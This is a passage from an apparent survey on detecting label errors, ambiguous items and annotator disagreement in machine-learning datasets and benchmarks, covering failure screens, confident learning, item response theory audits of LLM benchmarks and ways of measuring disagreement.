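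Šekrst and Geld object that a description can contain enough information to reconstruct the activity and still be wrong about what the activity does. This objection is less serious when developers are looking for data faults, because they can check the training examples themselves. A misleading description would lead them to search in vain. The case shows that a description can help developers find a real fault, but not how often this happens or how many faults the method misses.

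In a larger test, *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) gave a language model a conversation and asked it to predict whether a particular change to the prompt would alter the response. Access to natural language autoencoders, sparse autoencoders or a third tool for reading internal activity did not improve its predictions. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but the natural language autoencoder's output linked them causally in only 0.6% of the cases where a causal link existed. Karvonen and colleagues were not looking for faults in training data, so their result gives only indirect reason for caution about using these tools to find them.

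### Which faults attributions can show

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that attribution methods fail when people use them to answer questions they were not designed for. They were not designed to determine whether a label is right. Attributions can show that a model relies on a misleading feature if the feature is visible in the image and the user has some reason to suspect it. They can also help find faulty columns in a table, especially when applied to the model's error. They are poor at finding individual wrong labels, and they can miss a misleading feature that is diffuse, such as blur, or absent from the image. None of these experiments tested ambiguous items. An attribution map might draw someone's attention to a second object in a photograph, but it would not settle whether the label should allow for that object.

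*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) applies seven attribution methods to images that a classifier with over 90% accuracy had apparently got wrong. The model's answers often looked right to humans, which raised the suspicion that the labels were wrong. Further analysis showed that some labels were wrong, but in many other cases the label was correct and flaws in the image had hidden the true answer.

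## Wrong labels and how to find them

Feature attributions rarely reveal individual wrong labels. Other methods compare each recorded label with the predictions of one or more models and flag the item for review when they disagree strongly. Disagreement can also mean that the model is wrong, so the usefulness of such a check depends on how often models make real mistakes.

### Why better models make label errors matter more

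The earlier calculation of merely apparent failures assumed that a model's mistakes never match a wrong label, but in practice some do, and the model gets a point for each match. Suppose 50 of a test's 1,000 items have wrong labels, and a model matches five of these, so its answers to the other 45 count as failures. If it gives the true answer to 80% of the remaining 950 items, it has 235 apparent failures, and 45 of them (19%) are label errors. At 98%, it has only 64, and the same 45 label errors make up 70% of them.

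The score doesn't show this. The stronger model scores 93.6%, and a perfect model would score only 95%. A model can score above 95% on this test only by matching some of the wrong labels.

Real classifiers follow the same pattern. Guo examined the mistakes of each of 66 ImageNet classifiers. Wrong labels accounted for 18% of the apparent mistakes made by AlexNet, an early network, and 42% of those made by the most accurate model.

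### How hard test sets collect wrong labels

When models do well on a benchmark, researchers often build a harder one by keeping only the items that chosen models get wrong. ImageNet-A contains photographs that ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, got wrong. ImageNet-Hard contains photographs that CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, could not classify in any of 324 zoomed crops. This kind of filter, called a failure screen here, is meant to find hard items, but a correct answer also counts as a failure when the label is wrong, so the screen may collect label errors as well.

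Guo screened ImageNet's validation set for images that classifiers get wrong, using 103 public classifiers and the re-annotation by Volkov and colleagues. A single ResNet-50 gets about a quarter of the set wrong, and 28% of these images have wrong labels, compared with 11.1% of the whole set. The 66 classifiers in the main group all get the same 1,892 images wrong, or 3.8% of the set, and 61% of these have wrong labels. Another 26% have a correct label but show several labelled objects. Only 11% are correctly labelled pictures of a single object, the kind of hard image a benchmark builder would hope to find.

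A short formula connects these numbers:

θ = πc / f

Here π is the share of all images that have wrong labels, f is the share of all images that survive the screen, c is the share of mislabelled images that survive, and θ is the share of survivors that have wrong labels. In a set of N images, πN have wrong labels and πcN of those survive. Dividing πcN by the total number of survivors, fN, gives θ.

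Rearranging the formula shows how differently the screen treats the two kinds of image. The share of mislabelled images that survive all 66 classifiers is

c = θf / π = 0.61 × 0.038 / 0.111 ≈ 0.21

and the share of correctly labelled images that survive is

(1 − θ)f / (1 − π) = 0.39 × 0.038 / 0.889 ≈ 0.017

A mislabelled image is therefore about 12 times as likely to survive as a correctly labelled one. But 79% of the mislabelled images are removed, because one match is enough to remove an image and at least one of the 66 models outputs the same wrong label. Models trained on ImageNet have probably learned some of its mistakes, such as calling kayaks canoes.

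The fewer images a screen lets through, the larger the share of wrong labels. Each time the number of survivors halves, that share grows by a factor of about 1.4. It makes only a moderate difference whether the builder adds more models or gives each model more attempts. Guo fitted a curve to this pattern using the 66 classifiers, then tested it on screens built from 36 models of other kinds. Its predictions were off by 2.4 percentage points on average. It did less well on some other screens:

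| Screen | Predicted share of wrong labels | Measured share |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-D's rule (four models fail) | 41.5% | 41.4% |
| ImageNet-Hard's rule (CLIP fails on 324 crops) | 47.3% | 53.6% |
| ImageNet-A's rule (choice of 200 classes) | 60.4% | 24.1% |
| ImageNet-V2, all 66 classifiers fail | 45.7% | 66.7% |

The first three rows apply the published rules to ImageNet's validation images, so they do not measure the quality of the released benchmarks. ImageNet-A's rule is the clearest exception to the curve. It limits the model to 200 of the 1,000 classes, which leaves fewer ways to be wrong. Only 2.3% of the images survive, a rate that corresponds to a very strict screen on the curve. But the limit appears to remove correctly and wrongly labelled images at about the same rate, so it does not raise the share of wrong labels among the survivors. With all 1,000 classes allowed, 6.9%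 of the images survive and 28% of those have wrong labels, within four points of the prediction. The released ImageNet-A, which people also checked by hand, seems no worse than ImageNet itself. One annotator judged 10% of its labels wrong in a sample of 140 images that the annotator could decide.

The curve errs in the other direction on ImageNet-V2, a set of 10,000 newly collected photographs, and on CIFAR-10, a set of very small pictures in ten classes. Only 0.8% of CIFAR-10's test labels are wrong, yet seven of the 13 images left by one of the strictest screens were mislabelled. In a more extreme version of the 98% model example, Guo suggests that the CIFAR-10 models so rarely misclassify correctly labelled pictures that mislabelled ones make up much of what the screen leaves.

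### Ranking items by confidence in the label

An auditor can use the same disagreement that spoils a hard test set to find wrong labels. A classifier usually gives each class a probability, and its confidence in the recorded label is the probability it gives that class. The auditor can sort the items by confidence and check the lowest ones first. Guo ranked ImageNet's images by the 66 classifiers' average confidence and took as many from the bottom as had survived the strictest screen. Of these, 58% had wrong labels, compared with 61% of the images that survived the screen, and the two sets had 77% of their images in common.

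Müller and Markert (2019), in *Identifying Mislabeled Instances in Classification Datasets*, turned this ranking into a tool for non-experts in machine learning. The user supplies a labelled dataset and chooses what share to review. The tool trains a neural network on the data, runs it on the same data, and returns the items whose labels get the lowest probabilities. A network that had memorised the data would give even the wrong labels high probabilities, so the tool stops training early and randomly switches off parts of the network during training.

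Müller and Markert tested the tool on 29 datasets after deliberately changing 3% of the labels. Of the 1% of items that the tool ranked as most suspicious, an average of 84% had changed labels. The figure was 100% for a set of handwritten digits but only 18% for records of credit card defaults, which probably contain too little information to predict who will default. The figure also depended on the kind of mistake. On CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, it was 94% when a wrong label could be any other class, but 43% when the researchers swapped labels only within groups of related classes, such as flowers.

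Results on the original datasets were weaker. Müller and Markert reviewed 180 flagged pictures from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, and judged 64 of the labels wrong, though for a few of those they could not suggest a better label. On CIFAR-100 they found only seven wrong labels among 150 flagged pictures. They kept the recorded label when in doubt, so the true numbers may be a little higher.

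For any method that flags possible label errors, the share of flags that are correct is θ = πc / f, where π is the share of labels that are wrong, c is the share of those errors that the method finds, and f is the share of labels it flags. If 0.1% of the labels in a dataset are wrong and an auditor reviews the 1% ranked most suspicious, at most one flag in ten can be correct, even if the method finds every error. A low share of correct flags may therefore be due to clean data rather than a bad detector.

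### Confident learning

A simple ranking gives the auditor no stopping point. It also makes correct labels look suspect in classes that are difficult for the model, because the model gives those labels low probabilities. *Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) deals with both problems by setting a separate threshold for each class and counting the items that cross it.

The method begins with out-of-sample predictions, which come from a model that was not trained on the item being predicted. The program splits the data into, say, four parts, trains a model on three, uses it to predict the labels in the fourth, and repeats this until every item has a prediction. It then computes a threshold for each class, which is the average predicted probability of that class among the items labeled with it.

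Suppose a dataset contains four photographs labelled "fox" and four labelled "dog", with these invented out-of-sample predictions:

| Photograph | Recorded label | Probability of fox | Probability of dog | Likely class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Fox | 0.80 | 0.20 | Fox |
| B | Fox | 0.70 | 0.30 | Fox |
| C | Fox | 0.10 | 0.90 | Dog |
| D | Fox | 0.40 | 0.60 | Not counted |
| E | Dog | 0.05 | 0.95 | Dog |
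| F | Dog | 0.05 | 0.95 | Dog |
| G | Dog | 0.15 | 0.85 | Dog |
| H | Dog | 0.55 | 0.45 | Fox |

The threshold for "fox" is the average of 0.80, 0.70, 0.10 and 0.40, which is 0.50. The threshold for "dog" is the average of 0.95, 0.95, 0.85 and 0.45, which is 0.80. The program assigns each photograph to the class whose threshold its probability reaches, or to the more probable class if it reaches both thresholds. Photograph D reaches neither. A rule that took the most probable class would have flagged it as a dog, but a probability of 0.60 is low for a dog in this dataset, so confident learning does not flag it.

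The program then counts the photographs by recorded label and likely class:

| | Likely fox | Likely dog |
|---|---|---|
| **Labelled fox** | 2 | 1 |
| **Labelled dog** | 1 | 3 |

The two photographs off the diagonal, C and H, are the suspected label errors. To estimate how many errors there are, the program scales each row up to the number of photographs with that label. Only three of the four photographs labeled "fox" were counted, so that row's entries become 2.67 and 1.33. The "dog" row stays the same. The estimate is 2.33 errors among eight photographs, or 29%, and the auditor can use it to decide roughly how far down a ranked list to go.

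Northcutt and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the method finds exactly the label errors even if the probabilities are somewhat inaccurate. Roughly, each probability has to fall on the correct side of its threshold. The proof also assumes that the chance of a mistake depends only on an item's true class. This is reasonable in that annotators mistake leopards for jaguars more often than for bathtubs. But it ignores that a leopard half hidden in grass is presumably easier to mislabel than one in full view.

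The table of counts also shows which classes the annotators confused. In ImageNet, the researchers used it to estimate that 645 pictures of missiles were labeled "projectile", a broader class that includes missiles. It also showed them that the dataset has two classes for the same kind of swimsuit. A developer could read such a table as a short description of the dataset's faults, which is a form of data explanation.

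In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) applied confident learning to ten well-known test sets and checked how many of its flags were right. They showed each flagged item to five paid workers, along with clear examples of the recorded class and of the class the method suggested. The workers said whether the item showed the first class, the second, both or neither. The researchers counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five workers supported it.

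| Dataset | Content | Flagged items | Confirmed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 100 | 15 |
| CIFAR-10 | Small pictures | 275 | 54 |
| ImageNet | Photographs | 5,440 | 2,916 |
| IMDB | Film reviews | 1,310 | 725 |
| 20news | Newsgroup messages | 93 | 82 |
| AudioSet | Sound clips | 307 | 275 |

On average across the ten datasets, the workers confirmed 51% of the flags. That rate is too low to delete flagged examples automatically, but the flags save a lot of reviewing. On ImageNet, the workers had to look at only 11% of the 50,000 images.

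The confirmed errors imply that, on average, at least 3.3% of the labels in these test sets are wrong. The true rate may be higher because nobody checked the items that the method did not flag. For ImageNet, the confirmed errors come to 5.8% of the images, compared with the 11.1% that Guo derived from the full re-annotation. Confident learning therefore seems to have found about half of the wrong labels at best. Some confirmed errors also had no obvious correction. A majority of the workers chose the suggested class alone for only 1,428 of the 2,916 images. For another 597, most workers saw both classes, so those images are ambiguous rather than mislabeled.

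### Item response theory

Confident learning needs a probability for each class, but people who run language-model benchmarks often have only a table of which models got which items right. Item response theory, a set of statistical methods developed for analysing exams, can work with such a table. It assumes that stronger students should be more likely to answer any question correctly. If the best students do worse on a question than the weakest ones, the examiner should suspect the answer key.

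*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* applies this idea to 114 models and 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. Some of the items are factual multiple-choice questions, while others ask which of several responses to a request is best. For each item, the analysis fits a curve for the probability P that a model of ability s matches the recorded answer:

P = g + (d − g) · σ(a(s − b))

The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The difficulty b determines where on the ability scale the curve is steepest, and a determines how steep it is there. The floor g is the probability for a very weak model, which may be close to the success rate of pure guessing. The ceiling d is the probability for an arbitrarily strong model. A sound item has a ceiling near 1, however difficult it is, because a strong enough model would get it right.

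Suppose an item has two options, so that g = 0.5, and let a = 2 and b = 0. If the ceiling is 1, a weak model with s = −2 matches the recorded answer 51% of the time and a strong one with s = 2 matches it 99% of the time. If the answer key is wrong and the ceiling is 0, the weak model matches it 49% of the time and the strong one 1% of the time. The weak model's rate is almost the same in both cases, so only the strong model's answers reveal the error.

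The analysis first estimates each model's ability from about 16,300 items on which generally better models also did better, so that faulty items have little influence on the scale. It then fits every item twice, once with the ceiling fixed at 1 and once with it fixed at 0. The item's score is the average log-likelihood of the models' actual answers under the second fit minus that under the first. A positive score means that the item looks like one on which ability is a disadvantage. The score was positive for 874 items, about 5% of those analysed.

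Excluding items with no clear right answer, 98% of the 100 highest-scoring items and 95% of the top 200 had wrong labels. Of all 874 flagged items, 81% were either mislabelled or a matter of taste, compared with 3% of the unflagged items. A simpler method, which counts how many of the ten strongest models reject the recorded answer, reached 91.5% in the top 200. Much of the evidence therefore comes from strong models rejecting the recorded answer, and the curve fitting makes somewhat better use of it.

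These precision figures depend on the judgments of another language model, GPT-5.4, which read other models' arguments for and against each label. A human review of the highest-scoring items found that it detected many of the faults accurately. But strong models may share misconceptions, and GPT-5.4 would then confirm their mistakes. The method also needs many models. Precision in the top 100 was still 97% with 57 models, but it fell to 71% with seven.

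The audit traces the faults to three main sources. The most common is a mechanical rule for deciding which response is better. RM-Bench, for instance, takes a good response and a copy with an error planted in it, then shortens the good one to test whether models prefer style to substance. The shortening sometimes removes most of the good response. In one example, the user requests a program that finds the common elements of two arrays. The response labeled better restates the task in one sentence, while the one labeled worse contains a working program.

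A second source is mistakes inherited from older datasets such as GSM8K. In one GSM8K problem, Marin and his neighbour Nancy each eat four apples a day, and the task is to work out how many they eat in 30 days. The correct answer is 240, but the original answer key gives 150, and a multiple-choice version copied the error without offering 240 as an option. The remaining faults are questions with no single best answer, including some in which two options differ only by a space in the code for a formula.

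The analysis cannot fit a curve to an item that every model gets wrong, so the researchers examined those items by hand. All 108 ordinary language models in the study disagreed with the recorded answer on 27 items. The researchers judged 22 of these mislabelled and the other five a matter of taste, so none had a clearly correct label. This result is even more extreme than Guo's 61%, although the number of items is small.

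Wrong labels can also reveal that a model's benchmark score is inflated. Reward models score responses, usually to train other models. The preferences of one reward model, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, matched 78% of the labels that the audit had flagged as wrong on preference benchmarks, compared with 38% for similar models. Its training data may have included items from the benchmarks, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to such benchmarks. The audit does not establish which happened, but in either case the model's high score comes partly from matching wrong labels.

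### Rare items that look like errors

All of these methods flag items that do not fit a pattern, so they can also flag unusual items whose labels are correct. Brodley and Friedl (2011) warn in *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data*, first published in 1999, that exceptions to a general rule can look like labelling mistakes. Their method trains three different kinds of classifier on part of the training data and uses them to check the rest. A majority filter discards an item if at least two of the three classifiers disagree with its label, and a consensus filter discards it only if all three disagree.

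The two filters make different mistakes. Suppose each classifier independently rejects 20% of the good labels and accepts 20% of the bad ones. A majority filter would discard about 10% of the good labels and keep about 10% of the bad ones. A consensus filter would discard only 0.8% of the good labels but keep 49% of the bad ones.

Real classifiers tend to misclassify the same items, so the consensus filter offers less protection than this suggests. Brodley and Friedl tested both filters on satellite measurements labelled by type of land cover, such as tundra and grassland. They deliberately changed about 14% of the training labels.

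| Filter | Good items discarded | Wrong labels kept | Accuracy after training on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% | 76.5% |
| Majority | 20% | 18% | 85.0% |
| Consensus | 7% | 42% | 82.8% |

The accuracy figures are for a classifier that copies the label of the most similar training example. It scored 87.3% before the researchers changed any labels, so the wrong labels caused failures and the filters prevented most of them. Discarding a fifth of the good items did less harm than keeping the wrong labels. The objection may not matter much to a developer who has plenty of training data and cares only about overall accuracy.

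Losing rare items matters a great deal when they are the important ones. Another dataset describes the weather on different days in a region of Australia and rates any bush fire from 2 (minor) to 8 (severe), with 1 for days without a fire. With no labels changed, the majority filter kept 84% of the days without fires but discarded about 95% of the days with fires, leaving an average of 49 out of 972.

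The filter had removed nearly all the data a model would need to learn about fires, yet the accuracy of a decision tree trained on the rest rose from 62.0% to 70.6%. Roughly 70% of the days had no fire, so a model can reach about that accuracy by never predicting one. Brodley and Friedl suggest that the weather features may not distinguish the severity levels, or that the ratings were too subjective. Some ratings may well have been wrong, but the researchers think it highly unlikely that anyone recorded a fire on a day without one.

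Newer methods have the same weakness. When Northcutt and colleagues audited ten test sets, confident learning flagged a correctly labelled aeroplane because the photograph showed the view from inside the cockpit. It also flagged a sewing machine that was only partly visible, with most of it out of view. Item response theory can go wrong on very difficult questions. It flagged six of 165 questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that experts wrote and checked. On these six, weak models seemed to guess at random while stronger ones settled on a plausible wrong option, just as they would if the answer key were wrong. The GPQA audit treats all six labels as correct but did not verify them independently.

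If a model disagrees with an item's label but gives every class a low probability, the item may just be unusual, and confident learning does not count it. If the model is confident in one particular alternative, a label error is more likely. But the cockpit photograph and the GPQA questions show that models can be confidently wrong about correct labels. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* concludes that the models' answers alone cannot separate label errors from these model errors, and that a high score should send an item to review rather than change its label.

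A rare item differs from a label error in that its recorded label is true, and someone who knows the subject has to look at the item to decide that. Guo took the 5,735 ImageNet images that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers got wrong and compared them with two independent sets of human annotations. According to both sets, 444 of the images showed only the labelled object. A separate group of 36 models got 44% of these right on average, compared with 79% for the whole validation set. These 444 were the rare, hard and correctly labelled images that a failure screen is meant to find, and identifying them required human annotations.

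## Ambiguous items and disagreement between annotators

When people check a flagged label, they sometimes disagree on the right answer. Their votes alone do not show whether one of them made a mistake or each has a defensible answer.

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) defines a person's stable response set as all the options that the person would consistently endorse when working carefully. This concept helps to distinguish ambiguous items from label errors precisely. An item is ambiguous if the stable response sets of competent annotators contain more than one option between them. A label is an error if it is in none of those sets. A photograph is therefore ambiguous if one annotator consistently accepts both "mouse" and "desk", or if two annotators each consistently accept a different answer.

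### Sources of ambiguity

Some items have several true answers. In *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition*, Yung, Ignatev and colleagues (2026) study a task in which annotators decide how two neighbouring passages are related. In one item, a man lowers a window, and the next sentence mentions heavy rain and his annoyance at having no umbrella. Two annotators chose different labels, and both were right. One chose "concession", because he opened the window although it was raining, and the other chose "synchrony", because the events happened at the same time.

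Other items fall on a vague boundary between categories. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) give the example of a fact-checker who must label the claim "A recent study proves that coffee cures depression" as true, false or unverifiable. The choice between "false" and "unverifiable" depends on how much evidence is needed to call a claim false. Whole datasets can have this problem. In 20 Newsgroups, a collection of messages from the 1990s, each class is the mailing list on which a message appeared. In *Standardness Clouds Meaning*, Cech, Wegen and colleagues (2024) judge these labels imprecise but find the digit labels in MNIST well defined.

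A question can also leave out information that the answer depends on. *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle, 2026) takes its title from a real benchmark question that does not specify the championship, the year or the meaning of "richest". The recorded answer is Manchester City, so GPT-4o's answer, Leicester City, was marked wrong. Huang and colleagues used a language model to find such questions in four benchmarks, and it flagged between 15.9% and 53.4% of the questions in each. These shares are rough, since the model was right on only 71% to 77% of questions whose status was already known. *Identifying and Resolving Pitfalls of Knowledge-Based VQA Benchmarks* (2026) reports similar shares, 59% and 47%, for two benchmarks of questions about images. One such question, "How big can this plant become?", does not specify height or diameter.

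Huang and colleagues then had language models rewrite the flagged questions to fill the gaps. Scores rose in seven of eight comparisons, with GPT-4o going from 37.0% to 57.3% on one benchmark. These gains are an upper bound on the effect of filling the gaps, because the rewriting models saw the recorded answers. Some of the gains may come from label errors, since rewriting a question to fit a wrong answer would also raise the score. One question asks for the code name of a landing barge, but its recorded answer is "Operation Neptune", a military operation.

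Finally, people differ in their judgements and values. One person may always find "You're being ridiculous" offensive, while another never does. Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026), in *What Majority Labels Hide*, collected 6,731 YouTube comments in three Arabic dialects and asked three native speakers of each dialect which comments were sexist. The three speakers disagreed on 34.1% of the comments. People may agree about an explicit insult but disagree about religious advice on how women should dress.

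Carelessness probably explains little of this disagreement. The annotators were right on 98.3% of hidden check items and gave repeated comments the same label 93.4% of the time. But the check items were clear cases, so they do not show how carefully people judged the borderline ones. Expertise does not always remove disagreement. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) describes experts' disagreement over the safety of AI responses about mental health as normative.

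### Measuring disagreement

To measure ambiguity, researchers collect many votes on each item. The simplest measure is the share of votes for the leading answer. Entropy also reflects how the other votes are spread. If pₖ is the share of votes for answer k, the entropy in bits is

H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ

The entropy of the votes is 0 when all annotators agree and 1 when their votes divide evenly between two answers. If half the votes go to one answer and the rest are spread evenly over five others, the top answer's share is still 50%, as in the two-way split, but the entropy is 2.16.

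Disagreement between annotators limits the score that even an ideal model can reach. Suppose a test has equal numbers of items with each of the three vote splits below, and each item's label is the answer of one randomly drawn annotator.

| Vote split | Entropy | Leading answer matches the label | A second random annotator matches the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100/0 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 70/30 | 0.88 | 70% | 58% |
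| 55/45 | 0.99 | 55% | 50.5% |
| Average | | 75% | 69.5% |

A model that always gives the annotators' most common answer scores 75%. A quarter of its answers are marked wrong, but none of these is a mistake in any useful sense. No model could be expected to score higher without knowing whose answer became the label. A second annotator would score only 69.5%, so the model would seem to outperform people simply because it always gives the most common answer.

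Using the majority vote of three annotators as the label raises the ceiling only to about 79%. Three votes also measure disagreement poorly. On an item where annotators split 70/30, three random annotators agree unanimously 37% of the time, and their majority chooses the less popular answer 22% of the time. The right number of votes depends on the purpose. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) calculates how to divide a budget between items and raters so that a statistical test gives reliable results. Accounting for each rater's habits across items raised the best number of raters per item from 40 to 100 on the DICES dataset and from 9 to 20 on a toxicity dataset.

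In extreme cases, annotators disagree so much that their labels can't serve as a standard. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), a non-expert and a professional team labeled the same 90 items. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.17, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The paper concludes that no judge, human or model, can be validated against such labels. The models in the study agreed with one another more than with either human, so agreement between models would have given false reassurance.

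### Telling ambiguity from label error

When annotators disagree, their labels can include errors as well as defensible answers, and examining the reasons for each label is one way to tell them apart. Yung and colleagues did this for 100 items that the same three people had labelled. Of the 300 labels, 35% matched another annotator's. Another 31% differed because the text allowed several readings, 15% because the passage was hard to process or contained subtle cues, and 8% because of how the task was designed. The researchers found no justification for the remaining 11%, about one in six of the labels that nobody else had chosen, and counted them as errors.

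It was not always clear whether an annotator had judged an item or avoided it. One annotator tended to choose "no relation" when a passage was difficult, and may have done so to avoid the question even when the label was correct.

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets in which people compare pairs of responses from language models. Annotators disagreed about which response was better in 39% of the pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other, not counting pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference. Length was the most common reason, playing a part in 38% and 44% of the disagreements. For example, a question about whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift received one response of 356 words and another of 53. Underspecified requests played a part in 20% and 22%.

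Errors in the responses played a part in 14% and 24%, and some annotators may have missed these errors. The researchers inferred all these reasons from the responses and agreed only moderately about them (kappa just under 0.6).

Asking annotators to reconsider their own labels gives more direct evidence. Weber-Genzel and colleagues did this for the 500 items in VariErr, the dataset that includes the newspaper preprint item, and the annotators upheld 1,712 of their 1,933 written reasons. For 129 of the 878 distinct labels, no annotator who had chosen the label still accepted their own reason for it. Removing these labels lowered the average number per item from 1.76 to 1.50, so most of the variation remained.

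Chew and colleagues reanalysed these data with two definitions of error. When they counted any departure from the consensus as an error, ambiguous items had about nine times the odds of an error that other items had. When they counted only labels that the annotator later rejected, the odds were about a third lower for ambiguous items than for others. A majority vote would therefore treat as errors many labels that their annotators still defend. The ninefold figure is partly circular, because the researchers used the annotations to identify ambiguous items. Self-review also has a weakness, because some annotators may just be more willing to admit mistakes. How often people rejected their own labels depended strongly on the person and hardly at all on the item.

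Two rounds of annotation are expensive, so *EVADE* (Zuo, Plank and Peng, 2025) used language models to write and judge the reasons instead. Removing the errors the language models found improved a newly trained model more than removing the errors people found. But the language models justified answers too readily. Three of the four produced a reason for every possible answer to every item, and all four scored their reasons higher when they did not see the alternatives.

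A cheaper method uses training dynamics, the changes in a model's confidence as it learns. After each pass through the training data, a program records the probability the model gives to each item's label. Suppose the probabilities for one item are 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2, and for another 0.2, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.7. The first item has a low average (0.15) and little variation, while the second has a higher average (0.50) and varies a lot. *Dataset Cartography* (2020) found that items with consistently low probabilities, like the first, often have wrong labels. It calls items with widely varying probabilities, like the second, ambiguous, though people may find them clear.

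Weber-Genzel and colleagues tested this method on VariErr by ranking the 878 labels from most to least suspicious. They scored each ranking by average precision, which is 100% if all the errors come first. A random order scored 14.7%.

| Ranking method | Average precision |
|---|---|
| Random order | 14.7% |
| Average confidence during training | 22.8% |
| GPT-4, with access to the written reasons | 31.3% |
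| Number of annotators who chose the label | 40.8% |
| Number of annotators, with ties broken by average confidence | 50.4% |

Training dynamics alone did poorly at separating label errors from valid disagreement. Only about a quarter of the 100 most suspicious labels were errors, and roughly half were valid labels on items with several valid answers. The method did help when vote counts were also available. The model was small and trained on only 500 items, so a larger dataset might give better results. *Data filtering methods for training language models* (2026) suggests that labels flagged by both training dynamics and confident learning are very likely to be errors, but leaves checking this with experts to future work.

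### Whether to keep or resolve disagreement

When researchers know an item is ambiguous, they can pick one answer, accept several, score models against the whole distribution of annotators' votes, or drop the item.

Picking one answer suits tasks that end in a single decision, and clearer instructions can sometimes produce agreement. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) describes a project that revised its guidelines after a pilot and then collected five labels per item. All five labels were different on only about 1% of items, which the paper takes as evidence that unclear guidelines were not the main cause of the remaining disagreement. This evidence is weak, because a guideline with two plausible readings would probably split the votes three to two, and such an item would not be counted in the 1%.

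Scoring models against a single label per comment can also hide how they differ. GPT-5.6 Terra scored 0.80 against the majority labels for the Arabic comments, and AraBERT, a much smaller model trained on the task, scored 0.77. But Bazaid and Zubiaga found that the models made opposite mistakes. GPT-5.6 Terra flagged religious advice on modesty and neutral debate about gender roles as sexist, whereas the smaller models missed implicit sexism. The models made mistakes more often on comments that the annotators had disagreed about.

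Guerdan and colleagues would let raters select every answer they consider reasonable. Suppose every rater thinks that a comment could reasonably be called either toxic or not toxic. If they can give only one answer, half may choose "yes" and half "no", and they will seem to disagree even though they share the same view. Guerdan and colleagues tested five commercial language models as judges of toxicity, and the judge chosen by the usual method performed 34% worse than the one chosen by theirs. However, accepting several answers risks including mistakes. Accepting every label in VariErr would have included the 129 that annotators later took back.

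Scoring a model against the whole distribution of annotators' labels keeps more information than scoring it against a single label. Bazaid and Zubiaga use the distance 2|s − ŝ|, where s is the share of annotators who called a comment sexist and ŝ is the share that the model predicts. If two of three annotators called a comment sexist, a model that predicts 0.6 is off by 0.13, while one that predicts a definite "sexist" is off by 0.67. The choice of score can change which system wins. In a 2023 competition on detecting sexism in tweets, the team that ranked first when systems gave single answers ranked only 14th to 16th when systems had to predict the distribution. However, training on vote shares brought models closer to the annotators on contested comments but moved them further away on unanimous ones.

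Dropping ambiguous items makes sense when keeping them would penalise good behaviour. Zhang and colleagues found that language-model judges tend to pick a clear winner even when people disagree, and that they mark models down for asking what an underspecified request means. They propose removing such items from benchmarks that use these judges. For content moderation, this would be a mistake because it would remove a third of the Arabic comments, including many of those that moderators find hardest.

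Perspectivism is the view that disagreement is information worth keeping. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) recommends modelling the full distribution when opinions differ systematically between social groups, but improving the categories and guidelines when the categories overlap. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) similarly distinguishes disagreement that comes from beliefs and experience from disagreement caused by lapses of attention or unclear instructions.

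Some votes reflect no opinion, and keeping them would treat noise as a point of view. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) report that one annotator rated the same chatbot reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 at different times. They examined 44 cases in which someone rated the same exchange more than once and gave scores at least 15 points apart. They judged that the person had no real preference in 25 cases and seemed to have formed one on the spot in another 14. Only four looked like confusion or careless reading, and similar inconsistencies occur among annotators who pass attention checks.

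Removing inconsistent annotators can change a dataset's labels. In one dataset of harm ratings, it changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts, because the less consistent annotators rated content as less harmful, by about 13 points out of 100. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether this filtering produces better models. Consistency checks also don't detect annotators who consistently interpret a criterion differently, for example when one takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Disagreement is therefore most worth keeping when annotators have confirmed their labels and explained them. Having annotators label a small share of the items twice would be an inexpensive way to start.

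### What an explanation tool should display

The appropriate display depends on the cause of the disagreement, and so does the remedy.

| Cause | What to display | Reasonable remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Several true answers | All confirmed answers, and whether the model's output is one of them | Accept any of them |
| Vague category boundary | The competing definitions, with examples from each side | Clarify the definitions and relabel |
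| Missing information | The missing detail, and the reading that supports each answer | Rewrite the question or drop it |
| Different judgements or values | The vote split, the number of voters and any relevant differences between them | Score against the distribution, and report contested items separately |
| Carelessness or no settled opinion | Whether annotators repeated their labels and upheld their reasons | Ask again, or give the votes less weight |

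Many datasets record only one label per item, so a tool has no votes to display. It should then show that the level of agreement is unknown, because a single label looks the same whether everyone agreed or nearly half disagreed. Models cannot yet reliably predict the level of agreement. Bazaid and Zubiaga trained some models on vote shares and others to predict each annotator's label, and neither kind could reliably identify which comments people would disagree about.

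## Skewed data and misleading correlations

Even when every label is right and annotators agree on every item, a dataset can still be skewed.

### Four kinds of skew

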